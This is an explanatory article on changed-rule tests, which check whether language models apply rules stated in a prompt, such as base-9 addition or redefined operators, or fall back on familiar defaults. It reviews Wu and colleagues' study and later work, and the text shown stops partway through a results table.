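# Changed-Rule Tests: Do AI Models Follow Stated Rules or Familiar Defaults?

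## What a changed-rule test measures

A changed-rule test takes a task that a language model already does well, changes one of its conventions, states the new convention in the prompt and measures how far accuracy falls. For example, the prompt might ask for 27 + 62 in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so the answer is 100. (In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) Someone who adds in the usual way gets 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

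The sum comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), a study that applied the method to eleven tasks. The default rule here is base 10, the convention for addition in most written text, and the changed rule is base 9.

We have reason to expect language models to have trouble with changed rules because of how they are trained. Developers train a model to predict the next fragment of text by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next becomes more probable. The prompt is the text that a user gives the trained model, and the reply is the model's continuation of it. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Most of the addition in the training text is in base 10, so training can give the model a prior, which is a tendency towards the usual answer or procedure regardless of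 the prompt. A changed-rule test uses prompts that conflict with this prior.

### The task, its conditions and the gap

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function $f_w$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under conditions $w$. For example, if $f$ is addition and $x$ is the pair (27, 62), changing only $w$ from base 10 to base 9 changes the correct output from 89 to 100.

The prompt has two parts to match. One gives the task and the input. The other gives $w$, and in the arithmetic test it is a single clause about which base the numbers are in and which digits that base has. The model's answer, $h(f, w, x)$, is the output that the model makes most probable after both parts. The experimenter collects answers to many inputs under the default $w$ and under the changed $w$, marks each against the correct $f_w(x)$, and subtracts:

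gap = accuracy under the default rule − accuracy under the changed rule

An early version of GPT-4, with the phrase "Let's think step by step" in the prompt, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9, a gap of 59.6 percentage points. Those scores are out of date, since GPT-4o and o1-mini later solved every problem in a small experiment on number bases in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025).

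Wu and colleagues argue that if the default and changed versions are about equally hard, the gap shows overfitting to the default, meaning the model has learned a procedure that works only or mainly under the usual rule. But it is doubtful that the versions are equally hard. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average, so some of the gap may come from difficulty.

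A gap also means little without the accuracies behind it, because a model that gets every question wrong in both versions of a test has no gap. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about Wikipedia passages and about copies of those passages with invented names, numbers and dates. This test changes the content, not the rules, but a gap works the same way in both designs. Llama-3.1-8B had the second-smallest gap, 1.37 points, but ranked seventh on the invented passages, with 76.9% correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger gap, 3.37 points, but ranked first, with 92.3%.

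### What fresh examples leave open

Tests usually give a model new questions of a familiar kind. This method has a well-known weakness called contamination. If the model was trained on text from the web, a "new" question may already be in its training data, and the model may have memorised the answer.

Even without contamination, decimal sums can't show whether a model has learned to carry when a column reaches ten or when it reaches whatever the base is. The two procedures give the same answer to every sum in base 10, so testing more fresh sums doesn't help. In base 9 they give different answers to 27 + 62. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions supports a prediction of 95% on another sample from the same pool. Any conclusion beyond the pool also requires assuming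 that models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

The changed rule does not have to be new. Wu and colleagues stress that base-9 addition already exists and that the training data may include some of it. If the model was trained on examples of the changed version, the measured gap can be too small.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the model has one general procedure for every base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints model responses to 66 + 50 in base 7, where the answer is 146. Some of the working adds column by column and carries at seven. Some of it converts the numbers to decimal, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts that back to 146. Converting follows the changed rule, but all the addition happens in base 10, and each conversion is another chance for error. Reasoning and recall can therefore mix. The 2023 version of *Reasoning or Reciting?* places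 them on a continuum, partly because the models that did better under the default rules mostly did better under the changed ones too.

A changed-rule test measures whether a model follows instructions only if the prompt states the rule. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) turned two of the eleven tasks into training exercises and left the rule unstated, so that a model could learn it only from the training examples. A low score before that training is not evidence that the model fails to follow instructions, because it had not been told the rule.

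### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The literature calls the altered version a counterfactual task, which can be confusing because "counterfactual" has a different meaning in causal reasoning. There, a counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as whether parents would have collected their children on time if the daycare centre had not introduced a fine. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on the effects of policies, with daycare fines among the hardest cases, and *CausalT5k* (2026) places counterfactual questions on the third level of its scale of causal reasoning. Answering such questions requires beliefs about cause and effect, but adding in base 9 doesn't, because the answer follows from the rule in the prompt.

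Still, changing $w$ while keeping the task and input fixed loosely resembles an intervention in causal inference, where a researcher sets one variable and observes the effect. Wu and colleagues note this resemblance. But the experimenter makes the intervention, and the model only has to apply the rule it is given.

### Checking that the rule got through

A model might answer 89 because the clause about base 9 had no effect on it. To catch this, Wu and colleagues pair each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question with the same statement of the rule. For number bases, the question is which number comes next. The number after 18 in base 9 is 20, but a model still counting in decimal will give 19.

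The check mixes 100 numbers that end in the highest digit, where the model should carry, with 100 that end in 0, where it should not. The numbers ending in 0 catch a model that carries every time. But a model that ignores the changed rule and counts in decimal still scores 50%, because 21 follows 20 in either base. GPT-4 scored 90.0% on the base-9 check, while an early Claude model scored 47.5%, about what decimal counting would produce. Claude may therefore have scored near zero on the base-9 sums only because it never picked up the changed rule.

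A pass also calls for some caution. Wu and colleagues chose their checks by intuition, and a model may answer an easy question correctly without being able to use the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it and 40% of the time when asked to edit one.

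### Four causes of a wrong answer

A default error is a wrong answer that would have been right under the default rule, such as 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9. Default errors are the most direct sign that a prior influenced the answer, but a model can also make other kinds of errors on changed-rule questions, and the gap includes them all.

| Cause | Comprehension check | Likely answer to 27 + 62 in base 9 | Other evidence |
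|---|---|---|---|
| Not understanding the rule | Fails | 89 | A clearer statement of the rule helps |
| Understanding the rule but reverting to the default | Passes | 89 | Errors occur even on short, easy items |
| Slipping in a harder calculation | Passes | 80 (a lost carry) or another near miss | Errors grow with the number of steps |
| Guessing | Passes or fails | No pattern | The score matches chance |

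Counting default errors works only on items where the two rules give different answers. The sum 12 + 21 is 33 in both base 9 and base 10, so it cannot show which rule a model used, and Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answers differ. The marker has to compare each wrong answer directly with the default answer, because a default error may contain only legal digits. For example, the decimal answer to 66 + 50 is 116, and all of its digits are legal in base 7.

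The count of default errors can be turned into a rate in more than one way. The experiments in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) substituted a new answer into a passage, kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, and sorted the replies into the original answer, the substitute and anything else. The paper's memorization ratio divides the number of original answers by the total of original and substitute answers. If 100 base-9 sums yield 40 correct answers, 30 default errors and 30 other errors, the memorization ratio is 30 out of 70, or 43%. As a share of all wrong answers, default errors come to 30 out of 60, or 50%. Only the second rate counts the other errors, so the two kinds of rate should not be compared directly.

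Either rate can mislead. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of 5 + 6 in base 7, where 14 is correct and the scoring counts 11 as wrong. A model can answer 11 by ignoring the rule, or by working out the right quantity, eleven, and not converting it to base 7. With longer numbers, the two mistakes give different answers. For 27 + 62 in base 9, ignoring the rule gives 89 and not converting gives 81.

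The count of default errors can also be too low. A model that carries correctly in the right-hand column but uses decimal in the next will answer 90, which is not the default answer even though the default caused the error. Familiarity may also affect performance without ever producing the old answer. In the *MemoReason* tests, all nine models did worse on reasoning questions when the passage was invented and the answer had changed, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures matched the answer for the original passage. A low rate of default errors therefore rules out only the simplest explanation, that the model recites the familiar answer without doing the work. The prior may still have caused errors in other ways.

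Models also make slips under the default rule. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines ordinary two-number addition by frontier reasoning models and finds carrying errors and misalignment errors, in which digits from different columns are added together. Testing whether slips explain the errors under a changed rule therefore requires comparing accuracy at several number lengths under both rules. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* has a suitable design, with ten different digit counts in both base 7 and base 10 and 32 attempts at every problem. If the accuracy gap between the rules is small for short numbers and widens with each added digit, slips are a good explanation. A large gap on one-digit sums suggests that the changed rule itself is the problem.

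Guessing is easiest to overlook on yes/no tasks. In the chess test, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and had models judge whether short openings were legal. Of the 400 openings, 200 were legal only under the normal set-up and 200 only under the swapped one, so every opening had opposite answers under the two rules. A model that always follows the changed rule scores 100%, one that always reverts to the normal set-up scores 0%, and one that guesses at random or always answers "no" scores about 50%.

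A score near 50% therefore means no skill rather than partial skill. On 400 items, guessing alone gives a score between 45% and 55% about 19 times in 20, and GPT-4's 53.6% with the swapped pieces is within that range. (A model that followed the new rule on half the openings and reverted on the other half would also score 50%, and could not be told apart from a guessing model by its score.) Mancoridis and colleagues allow for chance by doubling the error rate on their yes/no questions, so that 1 stands for guessing; their average of 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. Scoring the "yes" items and the "no" items separately also helps, since a model may favour one word. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises that possibility about its own yes/no questions, where the original answer was always "Yes".

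## Familiar tasks with one convention changed

The best-known changed-rule tests come from a study that Wu and colleagues posted online in July 2023 and published in final form in June 2024. They gave eleven tasks to four models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, an early Claude from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. For most tasks, they ran each model with and without a chain of thought. The scores are dated but still useful, because the study tried enough different rules to show what makes a changed rule hard to follow, and later researchers have reused its tasks.

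### What changed in each task

The arithmetic test used 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases: 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16.

To test programming, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list, or the characters in a string, from 1 instead of 0. The prompt explained the difference with examples, and the model had to work out what a program would print. One program adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. For the list [4, 88], the answer is 88 in Python, where position 1 holds the second item, and 4 in ThonPy, where it holds the first. Wu and colleagues scored only the 113 test cases whose outputs differ between the two languages. In a companion test, the models wrote programs instead of predicting their output.

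In the spatial test, the model read a description of a room with three objects, such as a fridge on the west side, and had to give their coordinates. By default north was (0, −1), because in most image software the vertical coordinate increases downwards from the top of the picture. The changed versions swapped two directions, rotated all four or shuffled them. An answer was correct only if all three objects were in the right place, which has about a 17% chance of happening by guessing. As a comprehension check, the model also had to write out the new coordinates of the four directions in the same answer.

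In the logic test, the models judged whether a conclusion followed from premises. The default premises agreed with common sense, and one of the researchers rewrote them by hand to make them false. For example, if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants. The researchers told the models in the prompt not to use outside knowledge.

This table shows GPT-4's results with chain of thought. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

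| Task | Changed rule | Default score | Changed score | Gap | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 38.0 | 98.0 |
| | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| | Base 11 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 41.7 | 91.0 |
| | Base 16 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 24.2 | 100.0 |
| Running Python code | Numbering from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| Coordinates | North and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 27.0 | 100.0 |
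| | East and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| | Rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| Logic | False premises | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |
| Finding subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0 to 70.0 | 6.0 to 10.0 | 95.0 to 100.0 |
| Drawing | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| | Turned by 90 degrees | 86.0 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 |
| Guitar chords | Lowest string tuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
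| | Two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 100.0 |
| Notes of a melody | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 94.3 |

Chess and the card game SET complete the eleven tasks, and GPT-4 did worse on both when the rules changed.

GPT-4 scored 90% or above on most of the checks, so it had usually picked up the new rule. This was clearest in the rotated-room task, where it wrote out all four new directions correctly for all 100 rooms but placed the three objects correctly in only nine.

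The syntax test rearranged the words in 100 English sentences. For example, "They think LMs are the best" became "Think are the best LMs they", and the model still had to identify "they" as the subject and "think" as the verb. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 88% on normal English and 63% to 68% on the other word orders. With chain of thought the gap was small, partly because the score on normal English fell by 12 points while the other scores changed much less.

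In the drawing test, the models wrote code to draw 100 everyday objects, first upright and then flipped or rotated. Human raters judged the results. The prompt banned built-in functions such as "rotate", which would have let a model draw the normal picture and turn it afterwards. The comprehension check was whether a line at the top of the picture turned with the object.

In one of two music tests, the models gave finger positions for chords on guitars and ukuleles with altered tunings. In the other, they named a specific note from one of eight famous tunes, such as the fourth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in C major or in another key. GPT-4's scores were modest on both tests even under the default conditions.

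The other three models usually did worse under changed rules too. There were exceptions. With chain of thought, PaLM-2 scored 84% on the default coordinates, 95% with north and south swapped and 91% with the room rotated by 180 degrees. Claude was slightly better at finding subjects and verbs in every rearranged word order than in normal English. A large gap in GPT-4 therefore does not mean that every language model of that time had the same weakness.

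### What widened or narrowed the gap

The models did better when the changed base was a common one. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 got 82.3% of the sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. The other three models showed the same pattern, with much lower scores.

The coordinate results are similar. Some plotting software puts north at the top with positive numbers, so swapping north and south gives a familiar system. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 all handled this swap better than the swap of east and west. Claude did better on the east-west swap, scoring 71%, compared with 50% on the north-south swap.

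The guitar results are weaker evidence. GPT-4 did best with the lowest string tuned down from E to D, a common alternative called drop-D. Tuning that string up to F changes the pitch less but is much less common, and GPT-4 scored only 12.5%, about half its drop-D score. However, it scored 24.2% with an uncommon tuning that raises the A string to B, which is only two fewer chords correct out of 120 than with drop-D.

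Wu and colleagues reasonably inferred that familiarity explains these differences, but they could not count how often each rule appeared in the training data.

**How close the changed rule is to the default.** Closeness did not help in arithmetic, where bases 9 and 11, the closest to base 10, had the lowest scores. It seemed to matter more on the guitar, where GPT-4 scored 24.2% with the A string raised by one note, 14.2% with it raised by two, and 10.0% with the D string changed as well. The ukulele scores followed this pattern less closely, and one of the smallest changes, G to F, had the lowest score at 2.8%.

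A separate analysis of 1,204 logic problems gives better evidence on closeness. The researchers left the problems unchanged, asked each model whether it considered each premise true, false or uncertain, and used the answers to predict which problems the model would get right. Models did better when they judged more of the premises true, and worse when they judged more of them false or uncertain. These judgments should not matter to a model that works only from the premises.

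Writing out the steps (chain of thought) usually helped, but it did not always narrow the gap between default and changed-rule scores. It raised GPT-4's score in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6% but lowered its score in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. In the code-running test, it raised both scores, but the default score rose more, so the gap grew from 39.8 to 48.7 points. When the directions were shuffled at random, it lowered the score for coordinates from 34% to 13%.

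Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why asking a model to think step by step can hurt its performance. The request may lead the model to treat an easy problem as a hard one, or the model may have memorised which answers go with which questions without having a method it can spell out.

**Worked examples.** The researchers also put solved sums in the prompt, each in the same base as the question and solved column by column. For 25 + 68 in base 11, the example adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is written 12 in base 11, puts down the 2 and carries the 1. The final answer is 92. GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows (in percent):

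| Worked examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single example nearly closed the gap in base 8, so GPT-4's score of 60.2% without examples evidently understated its ability to add in that base. In bases 11 and 16, though, one example made its results much worse. Perhaps the example led GPT-4 to switch to column addition, which requires unfamiliar one-digit sums such as 5 + 8 = 12 in base 11.

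With sixteen examples, gaps of 11 to 13 points remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues say the scores were levelling off and conclude that more examples would probably not remove the gap. Their conclusion is most convincing for base 9, where going from eight examples to sixteen added only 2.6 points. The same step added 7.3 points in base 11 and 5.2 in base 16, so those scores might have kept rising.

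Worked examples also make the scores harder to interpret, because they show the model a method as well as the rule. A model that copies the method has less need to work out what the rule implies, so scores without examples better measure whether a model can apply a rule from its statement alone.

### Is the changed task simply harder?

The main objection to the study is that the gap may come from difficulty, for example from the longer sums in base 9.

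The difference in length is tiny. The sum of two random two-digit numbers has three digits 60.0% of the time in base 10, 61.1% in base 9 and 62.5% in base 8. By this measure base 8 is slightly harder than base 9, but GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9 without chain of thought. Its scores on the comprehension checks were also fairly close, at 98% and 90%. Neither difficulty nor a failure to understand the rule can explain a gap of almost 59 points.

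The sets of sums also differ in how often they require a carry. The researchers kept only base-8 and base-9 sums whose answers differ from the decimal ones, so all of these involve a carry. They did not filter the base-10 sums this way, and about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need no carry, which makes the base-10 set a little easier. But GPT-4 got 98.2% of that set right, so it must have been right on nearly all the sums with a carry.

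The two direction swaps are an even closer match. Each reverses one axis, either north-south or east-west. The steps are the same, but GPT-4 scored 71% on one swap and 23% on the other.

Difficulty does matter for longer sums. GPT-4's gap in base 16 grew from 24.2 points with two-digit numbers to 74.3 with four-digit numbers, a pattern that slips would produce. In base 9, most of the gap was already present with two-digit numbers, at 59.6 points, and it reached 68.8 with four-digit numbers.

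These comparisons show that difficulty alone does not explain the errors, but they do not show that a habit of using base 10 caused them. GPT-4 may have done badly in base 9 because it kept reverting to base 10, or because it had little practice in base 9 and made mistakes of all kinds. Either explanation would produce the same difference between bases 8 and 9.

GPT-4's 98.8% on the default version of the logic test is weak evidence of logical skill. The researchers chose 81 problems in which GPT-4 considered all the premises true and its opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have scored close to 100% by ignoring the premises and saying whether the conclusion was true in the real world. Its 82.7% on the version with false premises may be closer to its real ability.

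### Other limits of the study

Transposed melodies may require an extra step. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in A-flat major might recall the note in C major and then shift it. A model that did this could go wrong at either step. Wu and colleagues accept this but add that relying on the C major version would itself be a sign of overfitting to the default.

The extra step also seems too easy to explain the whole loss. GPT-4 named the right note 64.3% of the time in C major and passed 94.3% of the checks on the scales of other keys. If those rates carried over to a two-step method, it would score about 61%, well above its actual 44.9%. (This is only a rough guide, since naming the notes of a scale is just one part of transposing a tune.)

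Other shortcuts could make the gap too small. Suppose a model has memorised a logic problem about dogs, and the changed version replaces "dogs" with "headphones". The model could swap the word back and recall the old answer without reasoning about headphones. The researchers found no good way to prevent this and suggest it as a reason for the high scores on the logic test. ThonPy is better protected against this shortcut. Subtracting 1 from every position does not turn a ThonPy program back into Python, because dictionaries, which look items up by name instead of position, work the same way in both languages.

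Unknown exposure in training could shrink the gap in other tasks besides arithmetic, since the web probably also contains code for drawing rotated objects.

A July 2024 MIT News article on the study, *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, attributes much of the models' success on standard tasks to overfitting or direct memorisation. The paper itself is more cautious. It says that the models' abilities rest "at least in part" on procedures that do not transfer, and points out that most changed-rule scores were above chance. The paper's account fits the results better, because a model that had only memorised decimal sums could not have reached 82.3% in base 8.

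### Were the mistakes default errors?

Wu and colleagues did not systematically separate default errors from other errors, so their main results don't show how often GPT-4 gave the base-10 answer, 89, for 27 + 62 in base 9. They released most of the models' responses, so others could count the default errors. The published scores also contain a few indirect signs of them.

When the room was rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9%, below the 17% or so expected from random guessing. A model that kept using the normal directions would put every object on the wrong side, so we would expect a score below chance if GPT-4 often did this. With only 100 rooms, however, the gap is only just large enough to make bad luck an unlikely explanation.

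The drawings give stronger evidence. Raters noted which objects have a normal upright position, as a house does and a pen does not. When the task is to turn the object, leaving a house upright is a default error, but leaving a pen as it was is not an error. For a 90-degree turn, GPT-4's score fell from 93.1% to 21.3% on objects like houses, but only from 76.2% to 69.8% on objects like pens. Most of the loss therefore came from wrong orientation. GPT-4 may have turned some of these objects the wrong way rather than leaving them upright, but the researchers did find houses and penguins that it had left upright even though it had moved the line correctly.

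GPT-4 had trouble with more than orientation when asked to draw objects upside down. It also lost 18 points on the objects with no normal position, and Wu and colleagues describe some of the turned drawings, including a cake and a unicorn, as simplified or worse in quality.

In the program-writing test, GPT-4 probably lost some points by trying to apply the new rule and getting it wrong, rather than by ignoring it. On 111 of the 164 problems, the standard Python solution still works when numbering starts at 1, so ignoring the rule would have lost GPT-4 few or no points. The overall averages imply that its score on those problems still fell from about 90% to 81%. On the other 53, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

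### The same tasks on newer models

Later researchers have reused individual tasks from the study. In the small 2025 number-base experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem. The larger follow-ups are harder to compare with the original because each changed the scoring, the prompt or the calculation.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama 4. They used the original study's number-base data, plus tests of running code under an altered convention and of sentences with altered word order. They recast each problem as one of cause and effect. The model received a diagram of the causal links and the change to be made, and had to give the resulting intermediate value and final outcome.

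| Model | Number bases | Running code | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71.5 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini | 80.9 | 66.5 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.4 | 41.2 | 58.7 |

These are F1 scores for the final outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines how much of what the model listed was correct with how much of the correct answer it listed. F1 is not the same as accuracy, so we can't treat the difference between GPT-5's 82.7 and GPT-4's 38.6% as progress. There is also no score for the same tasks under the default rule, so we can't calculate the gap between default-rule and changed-rule performance. Some of the lost points may come from the causal format rather than the changed rule.

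*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) keeps the original wording of the addition question, in base 7, and tests small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. By default, the models mostly wrote a short, direct solution and often got the sum wrong. When the experimenters made the reasoning begin with a word such as "Okay", the models tended to write longer solutions and check their work, and accuracy rose by up to 60%.

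One printed answer to 66 + 50 shows how a short solution can fail. The model worked out that the right-hand digit is 6 and that 6 + 5 makes eleven, which is one seven and four left over. It said to write 4 and carry 1. That gives 146, the correct answer, but the model then wrote 116, the decimal sum. When its reasoning began with "Okay", the same model solved the problem by two methods, compared the results and answered 146. A default error can therefore appear at the last step, after most of the work under the new rule is done. (A single example can't tell us how often this happens.)

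In the original study, GPT-4 got worse at base 8 when it wrote out its steps (chain of thought). The small models wrote out their steps in both conditions, and going back to check those steps seems to be what helped.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested eight reasoning models with downloadable weights, ranging from 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication in base 10 (the default) and base 7 (the changed rule). Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems across models and lengths remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

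That contrast changes both the base and the operation, from addition to multiplication, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the base. Multiplication also requires far more steps as the numbers grow. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to solve 6% of the three-digit multiplications in base 7 and 74% of the four-digit ones. This increase suggests trouble with long calculations more than with the rule.

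The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit addition problems in base 7 on the first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. It could produce correct answers, but not reliably. A single-attempt test like the original would have given it a very low score, and anyone who asked it once would usually have got a wrong answer.

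## Operators and symbols given new meanings

One objection to the number-base tests is that base 9 may simply be harder than base 10. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by giving a familiar symbol a new meaning. If + means "subtract", the model has to subtract instead of add, and it has had plenty of practice at both.

The expression 7 + (8 * 2), where * means multiply, normally equals 23. If the prompt says that + means subtract and * means divide, the expression becomes 7 − (8 / 2), which equals 3. A model that ignores both new meanings will answer 23, which is a default error. A model that applies only the new meaning of + will answer −9, and one that applies only the new meaning of * will answer 11. A wrong answer can therefore show which symbols the model read in the usual way.

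A symbol's new meaning can also be an invented formula rather than the meaning of another familiar symbol. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a set of school-level word problems, each with its own formulas for +, −, * and /. In one problem, a + b might mean the usual sum minus 2, so that 7 + 5 equals 10. Having memorised the answer to the original problem doesn't help a model solve the changed one.

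### Do larger models hold on to familiar meanings more?

The first tests of this kind attracted attention because larger models did worse on them. Language models usually improve with size and more training text, and the opposite pattern is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find examples of it, which drew 99 entries and gave prizes to 11.

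One of the winners was Redefine, a set of 1,244 questions by Xudong Shen. A typical question redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one. Human crowd workers chose the intended answer to every question in a sample.

In every family of models, the largest model scored lower than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, while more than half of the largest were at or below it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the usual meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt. But the small models may also have answered some questions correctly without applying the new meanings. The digits 462 appear in the prompt, so a model that knows little about π can pick 4 by repeating what it has read.

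Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested whether the decline continued in a larger model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). On six of the contest's eleven tasks, PaLM's accuracy fell with size at first and then rose again. On Redefine it kept falling, as the first row of this table shows (accuracy in percent, with 50% expected from guessing):

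| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| One worked example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| One worked example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

A single worked example removed most of the decline. When the example included reasoning, accuracy rose with model size, but partly because the smallest model did much worse. The largest model scored 71.4%, which only matched the smallest model's score without help.

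A second early test used Python code. Python's built-in function `len` measures length, and `print` displays output. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. After this line, the code to display the length of x is `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and put a swap like this before each one. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to two continuations, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. For every function, every model gave the higher probability to the continuation that ignored the swap. Chance would give a score of 50%, so a score of zero is strong evidence that the models have a prior for the usual meanings.

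Accuracy was zero at every model size, so size affected only how strongly the models preferred the wrong version. This preference grew with size in the GPT-3 and OPT families, trained mainly on ordinary text. The CodeGen models, trained on code, showed little or no trend. These trends are uncertain because each family had only a few sizes.

This method measures which text a model assigns a higher probability, and it includes no instruction in words to respect the swap. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Two Claude models were right between 10% and 18% of the time, and the larger one did better.

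Later studies found the same decline only in some conditions. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave new values to physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt wording and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped the models from falling back on memorised values.

*Code over Words* (2026) compares two ways of stating unusual rules for a game. When the rules were in plain language, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 relied more on familiar meanings than the 8-billion version did. When the researchers instead wrote the rules as code that assigned values to variables, the larger model's score on the paper's measure improved from −0.18 to +0.29. The larger model could evidently use the rules, but only when they were written in a form that did not carry the usual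 meanings.

Scaling up a model's reasoning time does not seem to cause the same problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports very little decline on the contest's tasks when reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought.

### Running programs under rewritten rules

Redefine changes one meaning at a time and offers two answers. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first posted online in October 2025) introduces a much more demanding test, PLSemanticsBench. The model has to trace the execution of a whole program using rules given in the prompt.

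The programs are in a small language that looks like C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else choices and loops. The prompt contains a complete set of formal rules for running them. Under one rule, for example, a + between two numbers produces their sum. To change the meaning of +, the researchers replace the sum in that rule with a difference.

The rules come in two notations. The finer one has 78 rules, including three for addition: one to evaluate the left side, one to evaluate the right side and one to add the results. The coarser one, called K, has 36 rules, including one for addition.

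Each program comes in three conditions:

- Under the standard rules, every symbol has its usual meaning.
- With swapped operators, pairs of symbols trade meanings: + with −, * with /, < with >, "equals" with "does not equal", and "and" with "or". This affects 12 of the 15 operators and leaves words such as `while` alone.
- With new symbols, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace all the operators and also the words. The rules state what each letter does.

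In the main task, the model predicts the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the answer wrong. The simplest set has 162 programs with a median length of 19 lines, adapted by hand from coding exercises. The researchers replaced meaningful variable names with random ones to avoid giving hints.

Before the main test, the models took a comprehension check in which they matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions, choosing from five similar options. Most models scored close to 100% in all three conditions. Two of the weaker ones, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, scored only about 80% to 90% on part of it. The results show that the models could read the notation, but the check did not test whether they could apply a rule in a calculation.

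This table gives the percentage of the hand-adapted programs that each model got completely right. The first four models wrote out a chain of thought because they were prompted to, and the other seven are reasoning models.

| Model | No rules given | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Finer: standard | Finer: swapped | Finer: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |
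| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
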